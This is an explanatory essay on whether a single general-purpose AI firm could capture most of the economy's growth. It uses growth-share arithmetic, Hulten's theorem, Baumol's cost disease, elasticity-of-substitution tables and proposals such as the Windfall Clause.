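# Whether a single AI firm can capture economy-wide growth across sectors

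## What would it mean for one AI firm to capture the economy's growth?

A general-purpose AI firm is a company whose artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do useful work in most sectors of the economy, whether the company sells that work or competes in those sectors itself. Most companies are much narrower. A lift manufacturer's sales, for example, grow in the long run about as fast as the world's spending on lifts. A company whose AI could do the work of accountants, programmers, chemists and (with robots) warehouse staff might grow beyond the limits of a single market and outgrow the economy for many years. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether one company could take most of the economy's growth this way.

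The fear that a few firms will run everything is much older than AI. In *How lumpy AI services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) recalled that people like Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a main monopolist in each industry, and these monopolists then to merge. AI gives this expectation a new basis, because one product might be useful in every industry.

### Four claims

Someone who says that a firm will "capture" growth may mean any of the following:

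- The firm grows faster than the economy: its own output rises by a higher percentage each year than total output does.
- The firm accounts for most of a year's growth: more than half of the increase in total output appears as the firm's own. That fraction is its growth share.
- The firm comes to produce most output. Its output share, meaning its part of everything the economy produces in a year, passes one half.
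- The firm keeps most of the benefit of its products as profit, rather than passing it to buyers, workers or suppliers. Economists call this value capture.

A start-up that triples its sales from $1 million to $3 million grows much faster than the economy but captures almost none of the economy's growth. In a year when total output barely rises, a large but otherwise unremarkable firm can account for most of the increase. A small firm with a good patent may keep nearly all the benefit of a product that few people need.

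### Revenue, value added, profit and market value

Part of the confusion comes from the different ways to measure what a firm captures. Revenue is what a firm's customers pay it. Value added is revenue minus what the firm pays other firms for inputs, and the value added of all producers sums to gross domestic product (GDP), apart from taxes and subsidies on products. Profit is what remains for the owners after wages and other costs. Market value is the price investors put on the whole firm.

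A hypothetical economy has three firms, no government and no foreign trade. A power company sells $60 billion of electricity a year, $40 billion of it to an AI firm and $20 billion to a manufacturer. The AI firm sells all its services to the manufacturer for $80 billion a year. The manufacturer makes everything households buy and sells it to them for $200 billion a year. The power company buys nothing from the other two firms, and nobody pays interest or replaces worn-out equipment, so value added consists of wages and profit. Investors pay thirty times yearly profit for the AI firm because they expect it to grow, and ten times for each of the other two.

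| $ billion | Revenue | Inputs bought | Value added | Wages | Profit | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | 60 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| AI firm | 80 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 900 |
| Manufacturer | 200 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Whole economy | 340 | 140 | 200 | 140 | 60 | 1,200 |

The economy's GDP is the $200 billion of goods that households end up with. Total revenue is $340 billion because it counts the same electricity several times. The $40 billion of power that the AI firm buys is counted in the power company's revenue, in the price of the AI services, and again in the price of the finished goods.

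The AI firm's size depends on the measure. In the same year, its revenue equals 40% of GDP, it produces 20% of the economy's output, it earns half of all profit, and it makes up three quarters of the stock market's value. Only the 20% measures how much of the economy's production takes place in the firm. Its market value, four and a half times annual GDP, is the poorest guide to that share because investors are paying for all the profits they expect in future years, whereas GDP covers one year.

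A year later, the manufacturer sells $220 billion of goods at unchanged prices, so the economy has grown by 10%. The AI firm's revenue has risen to $100 billion and its electricity bill to $45 billion, which leaves value added of $55 billion. Its value added has grown by $15 billion, or 37.5%, which is three quarters of the economy's $20 billion of growth. Yet the firm produces only a quarter of all output. If its engineers have also bargained the payroll up from $10 billion to $22 billion, profit rises by just $3 billion, and the owners receive 15% of the economy's growth.

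Price matters even more than wages here. If the threat of an equally good rival forces the AI firm to charge $70 billion instead of $100 billion for the same work, its value added drops to $25 billion, less than it was a year earlier. The manufacturer's value added rises by $30 billion, and GDP stays at $220 billion. The AI contributes as much to production as before, but the AI firm's growth share is now negative. So even a correct forecast that AI will drive most growth doesn't establish how much of that growth will go to whoever sells the AI.

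Some of the benefit doesn't appear in any firm's accounts. A household that would have paid $50 for a service and gets it for $5 is $45 better off, but GDP includes only the $5. A firm could in principle account for most measured growth and still keep only a small part of the benefit it creates.

### Specialised and general-purpose firms

A specialised firm sells a narrow range of products and buys nearly everything else it needs. Its niche is the total spending on those kinds of products. The firm can grow faster than its niche for a while by winning customers from competitors, but once it has them all, it can grow only as fast as the niche does. For a general-purpose AI firm, the niche might be most paid work, and the limit on its growth is much less obvious.

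An AI firm can capture growth in other sectors in two ways. It can remain a supplier, like the AI firm in the example, and sell AI to every sector. Its share of the growth then depends on the price it can charge. Or it can build or buy businesses in those sectors, such as factories, law practices and shops, and use its AI to run them in competition with existing firms.

If the AI firm in the table bought the manufacturer, its share of output would jump from 20% to 70%, though the economy would produce no more than before. (Its revenue would be $200 billion, less than the $280 billion that the two firms had separately, because the sale between them would no longer count as revenue.) Any test of whether a firm has captured growth therefore has to exclude output that the firm merely acquired.

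In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) described versions of both routes, which he called an "AI black hole". AI companies with government backing could raise capital more cheaply than others and face lighter regulation, letting them buy land, energy suppliers, chip makers and the firms that build business applications of AI. They could also remain suppliers and raise prices after customers have cut their workforces and rebuilt their operations around AI. Going back would be costly for those customers, so the AI companies could take most of their profit. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Carvalho noted that it requires the leading AI companies to act together, since otherwise customers could switch to an equally good rival.

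Carvalho presented this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. Unlike the single firm in the question, his black hole is a group of companies in the United States and China, entangled with their governments. He also thought that GDP might shrink as people lose their incomes and skills, in which case the AI companies would come to hold most of the economy without any growth to capture. He allowed that AI might turn out to be cheap to develop and run, which would greatly reduce the companies' market power, and he judged this much more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 in January 2025.

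### A pledge for extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the most detailed proposal to take this possibility seriously, suggests that AI firms commit in advance, by contract, to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could explain them. It argues for asking firms while such profits are still improbable, because the promise then costs them little in expectation and may earn them goodwill from staff, customers and governments.

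They defined a windfall as annual profits of at least about 1% of gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries. They tied the obligation to world output rather than a dollar amount so that it would still make sense if AI made the economy much larger. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. The dollar amounts below use the International Monetary Fund's projection of about $126 trillion for world output in 2026, cited in International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Could Be Worth Far More*.

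| Annual profits as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Share of profits in the bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

A firm with profits of 2% of world output would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits above 1%. That comes to 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues put Apple's profits in 2018 at roughly 0.06% of world output. Only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second bracket, and they found no firm in history that would have reached the third.

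The report describes this outcome as "unlikely, but not implausible". In a shorter paper of the same name, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) considered a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, about 1.9% of projected world output, and called it optimistic to give a firm even a 1% chance of doing so.

A windfall in their sense is much smaller than the economy's growth. If a firm went from nothing to profits of 1% of world output over ten years, while the world economy grew by 3% a year, those profits would equal about 4% of the decade's growth. The firm's value added would be larger because it includes wages, but it would be nowhere near half of the growth unless the payroll were enormous. Still, the schedule extends to profits of 100% of world output, and in their 2020 report O'Keefe and colleagues considered what would have to be true for one firm to reach its higher levels. A company gains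 by working in many fields at once if the skills its AI learns in one field carry over to others. If those skills carry over badly, they thought that AI might instead produce a separate monopoly in each industry.

### Expectations in the industry

Elon Musk has made the boldest recent claims. His company SpaceX absorbed the AI developer xAI in 2026, and he expected AI to bring in more than all of SpaceX's other business from about September (*SpaceX could make $500 billion in 2028, Elon Musk says*). On an August earnings call, he gave $1 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 as an internal target and said that robot factories on the moon could eventually make the company a thousand times the size of Earth's economy. "It's going to happen," he told analysts (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots*). In October he wrote that he saw a path to SpaceX being worth "orders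 of magnitude more than the current Earth economy". A day later he added that he meant only that the probability was above zero (Mint, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX ambition grows*).

The October remark compares a market value with a year's output. As the three-firm example shows, a company can be worth more than annual GDP without producing most of it, although a valuation a hundred times today's world output would be hard to explain without enormous profits somewhere. The $1 trillion revenue target is only about 0.8% of current world output, and SpaceX's value added would be less than that because revenue includes what it pays suppliers. Musk's long-run case also depends on industries in space, powered by sunlight that nobody uses now. Such a company would outgrow the present economy mainly by adding a new one, without having to take over existing sectors.

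Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, disagrees that a single firm will dominate. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published, he wrote that the company's limit on investors' profits had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) He had a motive to say this, since he was explaining why OpenAI wanted to drop the limit. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* goes further, arguing that the companies that build AI models will probably not keep most of the gains even as a group. It predicts intense competition among them, with the profits going to hardware suppliers and to the businesses that use the models.

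Hardly anyone disputes that an AI firm can outgrow the economy for some years, as the leading ones are doing now. The dispute is over whether a firm can go on to capture most of the economy's growth, and then most of its output. To do that by selling AI, it would have to stay far enough ahead of its rivals to charge close to what the AI is worth to buyers. To do it by entering other sectors, it would have to run many different businesses better than the people already in them, who could buy AI too. Hanson thinks the division of labour stands in the way, because an AI firm will depend on thousands of other specialists, as firms do today, and will end up growing with demand for its own product. His critics reply that specialists need one another because no person or company can be good at everything, but that a sufficiently general AI might be.

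## What does growth arithmetic require of a firm that outgrows the economy?

A firm is part of the economy it outgrows, however general its AI, so its own growth also raises the economy's growth. This effect is negligible for a small firm but large for one that produces a third of all output, and a firm that produces nearly everything can barely outgrow the economy.

### The share identity

Suppose a firm has an output share of *s* at the start of a year. Over the year its value added grows at the rate *f*, value added in the rest of the economy grows at the rate *r*, and total output grows at the rate *g*. The firm adds *f* times its own starting output, and everyone else adds *r* times theirs. Adding the two increases and dividing by the starting total gives

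*g = s × f + (1 − s) × r*

Total growth is the average of the firm's growth rate and that of the rest of the economy, weighted by their shares of output. If a firm with 10% of output grows by 50% while the rest grows by 3%, total output grows by 5% + 2.7% = 7.7%. This equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for any firm in any year.

Subtracting *g* from *f* gives the firm's lead over the economy as a whole:

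*f − g = (1 − s) × (f − r)*

The firm's lead over the economy equals its lead over all other producers multiplied by their share of output. In the example, the firm's lead over the economy is 42.3 percentage points. At the same two growth rates, a firm with 90% of output would lead by only 4.7 points, because the economy would be growing by 45.3%. The lead shrinks as the firm's share rises, even if the firm keeps growing at the same rate.

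To follow the share over many years, it helps to look at the ratio *s*/(1 − *s*), which is the firm's output divided by everyone else's. Each year the top of this fraction grows by the factor 1 + *f* and the bottom by the factor 1 + *r*, so

*next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + f) / (1 + r)*

If the firm and the rest of the economy each grow at a steady rate and the firm grows faster, the ratio of the firm's size to the rest of the economy's rises by the same percentage every year without limit. The firm's share of the whole economy can't pass 100%, and it follows an S-curve over time. While the firm is small, its share is almost equal to the ratio and grows almost exponentially. The share gains the most percentage points per year when it is around 50%, then flattens out as it approaches 100%.

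### An invented firm

A firm with $50 billion of value added in a $120 trillion world economy accounts for about 0.04% of output. The rest of the economy, assumed here to grow by 3% a year, produces 2,399 times as much as the firm. For the firm to reach a 10% share, the ratio of its output to the rest of the economy's must rise to 1 to 9, about 267 times its starting level. For it to reach half of all output, that ratio must rise 2,399-fold.

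If the firm doubles every year, the ratio grows by a factor of 2/1.03, or about 1.94, each year. The firm reaches 10% of output in about 8.4 years and half in about 11.7. If it grows by 20% a year, which most companies would consider excellent, the yearly factor is about 1.17, and reaching those shares takes about 37 and 51 years.

The doubling firm's path looks like this:

| Year | Firm's value added | Output share | Growth of total output over the next year | Firm's share of that growth |
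|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 billion | 0.04% | 3.0% | 1% |
| 4 | $800 billion | 0.6% | 3.6% | 16% |
| 6 | $3.2 trillion | 2.2% | 5.1% | 43% |
| 8 | $12.8 trillion | 7.8% | 10.5% | 74% |
| 10 | $51.2 trillion | 24% | 26% | 91% |
| 12 | $205 trillion | 54% | 56% | 98% |
| 14 | $819 trillion | 82% | 82% | 99% |

After doubling every year for four years, the firm is sixteen times its original size but still produces well under 1% of the economy's output. Its later rise from 10% to 90% of output takes less than seven years. Someone who looked only at output shares would see little change until quite late.

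The growth rates must measure the money value of what the firm produces rather than its volume. If the firm doubles the amount of AI work it delivers each year but the price of that work falls by 40% a year relative to other goods, its revenue grows by only 20% a year (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). If value added keeps pace with revenue, the firm needs 51 years to reach half of output, not 11.7.

The 3% for everyone else is also an assumption, and AI is a reason to doubt it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can do essentially all work, including building more machines. Growth in these models speeds up dramatically because capital can multiply without more workers. In one version, where land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income, full automation raises the economy's long-run growth rate more than tenfold. If the rest of the economy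 grew by 30% a year, the doubling firm would need about 18 years to reach half of output, and the share of the firm growing at 20% would shrink.

### Growth share and output share

A firm can account for a large share of a year's growth while it is still a small part of the economy. Suppose a firm that produces 1% of the economy's output doubles in a year while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. The firm adds 1% to total output and everyone else adds 2.97%, so the firm accounts for about 25% of the growth.

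In general, the ratio of the firm's added output to everyone else's equals its relative size, *s*/(1 − *s*), multiplied by *f*/*r*. The firm accounts for more than half of total growth once *s*/(1 − *s*) is greater than *r*/*f*. The doubling firm reaches that point at an output share of 2.9%, after about 6.4 years, which is more than five years before it produces half of output. The firm growing at 20% reaches it at a share of 13%, after about 38 years.

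A low *r* has the same effect as a high *f*. In a year when the rest of the economy grows by 0.5%, a firm with 1% of output needs to grow by only 50% to account for half of all growth.

If the economy grows slowly, a large share of growth also takes a long time to become a large share of output. A firm that starts from almost nothing and takes 60% of all growth every year will own half of output only when the economy is six times its starting size. At 3% growth a year, that takes about 61 years. The doubling firm gets there much sooner because its own growth raises the economy's growth rate.

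### What the identity leaves open

None of this arithmetic establishes what caused the growth. When the firm with 1% of a $120 trillion economy doubles, it adds $1.2 trillion and everyone else adds about $3.6 trillion. At least three histories fit these figures:

- Other firms would have grown by 3% anyway, and the AI firm produced $1.2 trillion that nobody would otherwise have produced.
- Other firms would have grown by 4%, but the AI firm took $1.2 trillion of business from them. Total output is no higher than it would have been without it.
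- Other firms would have grown by only 2%, and the AI they bought made up the difference. The AI firm caused more growth than its own accounts contain.

The identity also doesn't show whether the growth can last. Between years 10 and 12 of the table, the doubling firm's value added has to rise by about $154 trillion, more than the whole economy produced at the start. The firm would need enough electricity, chips and buildings to produce that much more, and customers who want to buy it. A growth rate observed over three years doesn't establish whether any of this will happen.

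### Solow's growth accounting

Economists usually start separating the causes of growth with a method Robert Solow published in 1957. It divides output growth into the part that comes from using more inputs and the part from using them better. Suppose capital earns a third of income and labour two thirds, and in a given year the capital stock grows by 3%, hours of work by 1.5%, and output by 3%. More capital accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth (a third of 3%) and more labour for another (two thirds of 1.5%). The remaining point is growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, which is output per unit of all inputs together. A textbook page from Macmillan defines this residual as the change in output that changes in inputs can't explain.

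If the AI firm doubled its output by hiring twice as many people and renting twice as many machines, its productivity hasn't changed. In a competitive market, those people and machines would have produced about as much elsewhere, so total output is roughly what it would have been, even though the firm's growth share is 25%. If the firm doubled its output with the same staff and equipment, most of the increase probably adds to total output.

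Market power makes the Solow residual a less reliable measure of productivity growth. According to *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*, it isolates changes in productivity only under competition and constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output. Under those conditions, a change in demand shouldn't affect the residual, but tests in many industries found that it does. The leading explanation was market power together with increasing returns. An AI firm that captured most growth by selling AI would very likely have both.

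### Hulten's theorem and Domar weights

Solow's method treats the economy as one big producer. In reality firms buy from one another, and a better AI model might matter mostly through what its customers do with it. Charles Hulten's *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978) contains the standard result for that case. In a competitive economy, the effect of one producer's productivity gain on total productivity is

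*change in total productivity = (producer's sales / GDP) × change in producer's productivity*

with both changes in percent. When several producers improve, their effects add up. The fraction of sales over GDP is the producer's Domar weight, after the economist Evsey Domar, who proposed it in 1961.

In the three-firm economy described earlier, the AI firm sold $80 billion of services in an economy with a GDP of $200 billion, so its Domar weight is 40%. Its output share is 20%, because it spends half of its revenue on electricity. Sales are the right measure because a 1% gain in productivity lets the firm do the same work with 1% less of every input, including electricity. That frees $0.8 billion of resources, or 0.4% of GDP, for other uses. The theorem assumes competition, so the firm's $30 billion of profit has to be the ordinary return on scarce equipment.

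Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, gives a short proof. In a competitive economy without distortions, prices measure what one more unit of each good is worth to households. If a producer becomes 1% more productive and nobody changes what they do, its output rises by 1%, which is worth 1% of its sales. People will then rearrange production to use the gain, but for a small change this adds almost nothing because production was already arranged as well as it could be. Dividing the producer's sales by GDP gives its Domar weight.

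Domar weights can add up to more than 100%. In the three-firm economy they are 30% for the power company, 40% for the AI firm and 100% for the manufacturer, or 170% in total. If all three became 1% more productive, GDP would rise by about 1.7%, because better power generation makes AI cheaper to run and cheaper AI lowers the manufacturer's costs.

Hulten also distinguished productivity change that originates in a sector from the effect of productivity change on that sector. Suppose the AI firm finds a way to do 10% more work with the same staff, machines and electricity, and competition forces it to pass the saving on. Its price falls by 9%, the manufacturer gets 10% more AI work for the same $80 billion, and GDP rises by nearly 4%. The AI firm's revenue is unchanged, but consumer goods are cheaper, so the incomes earned at all three firms buy nearly 4% more. The AI firm caused all of the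 growth and receives a fifth of it, the same as its previous share of output.

Farming is a more extreme case. ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a series of posts by an engineer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that more than half of people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines took over most of that work, yet nobody would say that farm machinery does half of the economically valuable work today. A reader, robo, objected that someone in 1800 who asked what share of the modern economy depends on mechanised farming would get a tiny number and wrongly conclude that mechanisation hadn't mattered. I think both are right, because farm machinery was enormously important to growth but its makers never came close to owning the economy.

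Economists have applied the same logic to AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives it for a model economy with a separate AI sector. While AI is replacing workers in that model, a 1% gain in AI productivity raises GDP by 1% times the sector's Domar weight. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut costs by 10% on tasks that make up a fifth of the economy, productivity would rise by about 2%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) starts from the same two quantities. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important channels, such as AI speeding up research, which could double the rate of productivity growth. Neither Acemoglu's calculation nor Penn Wharton's divides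 the gain between AI companies and their customers.

### Where the approximation fails

Hulten's theorem can fail even for small changes if the economy isn't competitive and free of distortions. In *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), where firms carry debt and can default, a sector with a small Domar weight can have a large effect on welfare. The theorem also fails when firms have market power, because prices then no longer equal costs.

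Hulten's theorem can fail for large productivity changes, even in a perfectly competitive economy. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares the American retailer Walmart with electricity production. The two have similar sales relative to US GDP, a ratio called the Domar weight, so the theorem assigns them the same importance. But losing most of the country's electricity would do far more damage than losing most of Walmart. The theorem fails here because Domar weights themselves change when productivity changes a lot. Oil's share of world spending, for example, rose sharply during the crises of the 1970s, and accounting for that rise nearly triples the estimated damage to world output.

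How the weights change depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. Suppose households spend 40% of their money on one firm's AI services and 60% on everything else. The firm then becomes ten times as productive, but no workers or machines move between the two parts of the economy. The firm sells everything it can make at the market-clearing price.

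| Elasticity of substitution | Total output afterwards (before = 1) | AI firm's share of spending | AI firm's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 6% | −54% |
| 1 | 2.51 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 3.48 | 68% | 79% |

A 1% improvement would raise total output by about 0.4% in every row, as Hulten's theorem predicts. After a tenfold improvement, the results differ widely between rows. With an elasticity of 0.5, people soon have all the AI services they want, the price collapses, and the firm has less income than before. With an elasticity of 2, people keep replacing other goods with AI, and the firm takes most of the growth. Spending shares stay constant only when the elasticity is exactly 1, which is the special case where Hulten's formula also holds for large changes.

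The evidence suggests that elasticities between whole sectors are below 1. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that sectors with slow productivity growth took up a rising share of US sales between 1948 and 2014, which lowered cumulative productivity growth by about 20 percentage points. They noted, though, that substitution dominates between firms in the same sector, because customers can easily switch to a better supplier. A firm that improves quickly can therefore gain a larger share of the economy while it is replacing its rivals, but once it supplies the whole sector, further improvement can lower that share. How far a general-purpose AI firm's share can grow depends largely on whether AI services behave like one more sector or like a better supplier in every sector.

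## Why do specialised firms end up growing with demand for their product?

A specialised firm can grow faster than demand for its product only while it can take customers from rivals, and a very good firm can win them all within a few decades. Suppose a lift manufacturer receives 10% of the world's spending on lifts. If that spending grows by 3% a year and the manufacturer grows by 15% a year because its lifts are better, it will have every customer after about 21 years.

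A firm that owns its whole niche can still raise prices. Owners of tall buildings, for example, would pay a lot more for a lift before they would go without one. But the gain is one-off, because at some price builders put up lower buildings or another firm starts making lifts. In the long run, the firm's growth depends on what changes how much people spend on its product.

### Prices, incomes and spending

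The simplest way to model this is to assume a constant elasticity of substitution, written σ. When a product's price falls by 1% relative to other prices, people buy about σ% more of it relative to other things. For a niche that is a small part of the economy, this gives

*growth of spending on the niche ≈ growth of total spending + (1 − σ) × change in the niche's relative price*

A lower price reduces spending directly, because each unit costs less, and raises it indirectly, because people buy more units. If σ is below 1, the direct effect is larger. The table shows what happens when a product's relative price halves.

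| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Quantity bought, relative to other goods | Spending, relative to total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | falls to 71% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | stays the same |
| 2 | 4 times as much | doubles |

If total spending grows by 3% a year and the niche's relative price falls by 5% a year, spending on the niche barely grows when σ is 0.5 but grows by about 8% a year when σ is 2.

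People also change what they buy as they get richer. The income elasticity of a product is the percentage by which spending on it rises when incomes rise by 1% and relative prices stay the same. If incomes grow by 3% a year, spending on a product with an income elasticity of 0.5 grows by 1.5%, and spending on one with an income elasticity of 1.5 grows by 4.5%. A firm selling the second product outgrows the economy, but slowly. At these rates, a product that starts with 1% of all spending would take about 160 years to reach 10%. It also couldn't outgrow the economy indefinitely, because income elasticities, weighted by spending, have to average 1. As a luxury takes up more of people's budgets, its elasticity has to fall towards 1.

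### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what happens to an economy when some sectors improve much faster than others. A barber gives about as many haircuts an hour as a century ago, while a factory worker makes far more goods. Barbers' wages still have to rise, or they would leave for better-paid work, so haircuts get more expensive relative to goods. If people keep getting their hair cut, haircuts take up a growing share of spending and factory goods a shrinking share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it means that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy because it improves quickly.

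Farming is the standard example of a sector whose share of the economy shrank as its productivity rose. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reported that productivity in US farming grew by 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, or roughly tenfold overall. Productivity in private business grew by 1.2% a year over about the same period. Yet Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, described agriculture's share of both GDP and employment as "falling toward zero". Low income elasticity explains part of this, since people don't eat proportionally more as they get richer.

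Computing is a better comparison for AI, because people have found new uses for it for decades. Productivity in the US computer industry grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, and a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Despite these gains, Jones and Tonetti found that the share of private business income that computers earn for their owners rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. This figure covers computers as equipment and leaves out much of what companies earn from new products built on cheap computing. It also comes from data published in 2024, so it misses most of the boom in AI data centres.

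Aghion and colleagues built Baumol's argument into a model of automation. Output requires many different tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between them. Workers do each task until someone automates it, and from then on capital (machines and computers) does it. If β is the fraction of tasks that capital does and K/L is the amount of capital per worker, then with σ = 0.5

*income from automated tasks / income from human tasks = (β / (1 − β))² ÷ (K / L)*

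With half of all tasks automated and two units of capital per worker, this ratio is 1 to 2, so automated tasks earn a third of all income. If capital per worker then doubles and nobody automates anything new, their share falls to a fifth. To keep it at a third, people would have to automate about 59% of tasks. More capital therefore lowers the share of income that automated tasks earn, unless people automate enough new tasks to offset it.

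Aghion and colleagues gave an example in which people automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost everything, but their share of income levels off at about a third. The few tasks still done by people are essential and hard to expand, so the people doing them earn the other two thirds. If a single firm owned every machine in that economy, it would get only about a third of the economy's output. Aghion and colleagues cautioned that a different pace of automation would give a different result, and that economists don't know enough to say which pace is realistic.

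*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that software is about 2% of US GDP, so infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports another of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, amounting to half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. That estimate is very sensitive to the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the displaced workers produce nothing else, a constant-elasticity formula gives a 19% rise when σ is 0.2, but GDP doubles when σ is 0.5. In either case, competing sellers of an unlimited product would drive its price to zero and earn nothing from it.

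The evidence for low elasticities of substitution is fairly good, though indirect. Jones and Tonetti assumed an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They based this on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and argued that the elasticity between tasks should be lower. But these estimates come from an economy whose machines could each do only a few kinds of work.

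### New products and adjacent markets

Elasticities also change over a product's life. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, the economist Phil Trammell described a hump-shaped pattern in a product's share of GDP. A new product is expensive at first, and its share is close to zero. As it gets cheaper, the quantity sold rises faster than the price falls, so its share grows. Eventually people have nearly as much of it as they want, and further price cuts reduce its share. Computing appears to have followed this path. Trammell added that something like Baumol's cost disease could persist even after machines do all the work, because most spending would always be on whatever products were in the middle of their lives.

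AI could still be at the stage where price cuts increase total spending on it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) preliminarily estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for AI models is just above 1, so a price cut raises total spending on them only slightly. Customers may respond more strongly to price cuts once they've had years to reorganise their work around AI.

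A firm can escape the decline of an old product by launching new ones, but it needs many to become a large part of the economy. At their peak, computers accounted for 4.3% of private business income. A firm would need about a dozen niches of that size, all near their peaks at the same time, to produce half of output.

A firm can also outgrow demand for its product by entering adjacent markets. Suppose it fully controls ten niches of equal size, each growing as fast as the economy. To outgrow the economy by 10% a year, it has to take over one more niche in the first year, and 100 a year by the time it has 1,000. It can also start making the inputs it used to buy, which raises its value added even if its sales stay the same, but this means entering its suppliers' markets.

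For the economy as a whole, automating more tasks seems to have mattered more than improving machines at tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti estimated that about 87% of US productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but no more tasks had been automated. They called their measurement of automation "heroic" because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks had been automated and when, and they labelled the paper's numbers preliminary. If the result is even roughly right, a firm whose AI keeps getting better at the same jobs should expect much less growth than one whose AI keeps learning new jobs.

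### The wage bill as a market

An AI that can replace workers in every sector has a much larger potential market than any earlier product. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, though tasks are poor substitutes for one another. A firm selling AI could therefore capture, task by task, the money that employers now pay workers. It would act like a better supplier in each sector until no workers were left to replace.

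Labour received about 65% of US private business income between 1950 and 2023. If that fraction applied to a $120 trillion world economy, the wage bill would be about $78 trillion a year. A firm with $50 billion of value added could grow more than 1,500-fold before it matched that wage bill. A firm that started with 10% of the lift market could grow only tenfold by taking its rivals' sales.

But the AI firm wouldn't necessarily receive what the workers used to earn. Suppose an occupation costs employers $1 trillion a year, AI can do the same work at a tenth of the cost, and competition forces sellers to charge no more than that. With an elasticity of 0.3, employers buy about twice as much of the work, and their spending on it falls to about $200 billion. Even if one firm made all those sales, it would have to take over five such occupations to collect what workers in one used to earn. A firm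 without rivals could charge just under the workers' wages and collect nearly the whole $1 trillion.

In *The Great Inflection*, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy debated how quickly AI could spread across tasks. Besiroglu argued that earlier machines automated small pieces of production and often required expensive changes elsewhere, while an AI as capable as a person could take over many tasks at once. He also argued that if AI made knowledge work cheap, manufacturing and construction would become relatively expensive, and investors would concentrate on automating them. Clancy replied that expensive labour has always rewarded automation, yet US growth has stayed at around 2% a year for more than a century. Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth would probably require automation to speed up or become complete.

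The historical record Clancy describes is strong evidence against assuming that the next wave of automation will be different just because it's impressive. It is weaker evidence about an AI that can do nearly everything, because no previous technology came close. How quickly a firm enters new occupations matters a great deal if it is trying to outgrow the economy, because slow entry gives prices in the old ones time to collapse.

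### Restrepo's model of an economy run on computing power

What happens once AI can do all the work? Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled an economy in which computing power, or compute, can do every economically valuable kind of work and keeps becoming more abundant. He divided work into two types:

- Bottleneck work is essential to growth. Output can't keep growing unless the economy does more of this work or its value rises without limit. Restrepo suggested energy production, logistics and science as possible examples.
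- Accessory work (which he later called supplementary) isn't essential. The economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it. Crafts and fine dining might be examples.

Every kind of work has a price in compute, meaning the amount of computing needed to do what one person does. If people kept some bottleneck task to themselves, the rest of production would expand and that task would hold it back. It would become so valuable that using compute for it would pay. Eventually compute does at least part of every bottleneck task, and people either help with that work or do accessory work that isn't worth automating. From then on

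*output = A × (compute + human work measured in compute)*

where A is the amount of output that one unit of compute produces. (For people doing accessory work, the measure is somewhat below the compute it would take to replace them.) Output used to depend on combining people with machines, and now the two simply add up. If human work is worth 100 units of compute and there are 100 units of actual compute, people earn half of all income. With 900 units of compute they earn 10%, and with 9,900 they earn 1%. Their wages stay the same throughout, but nearly all new income goes to whoever owns the compute.

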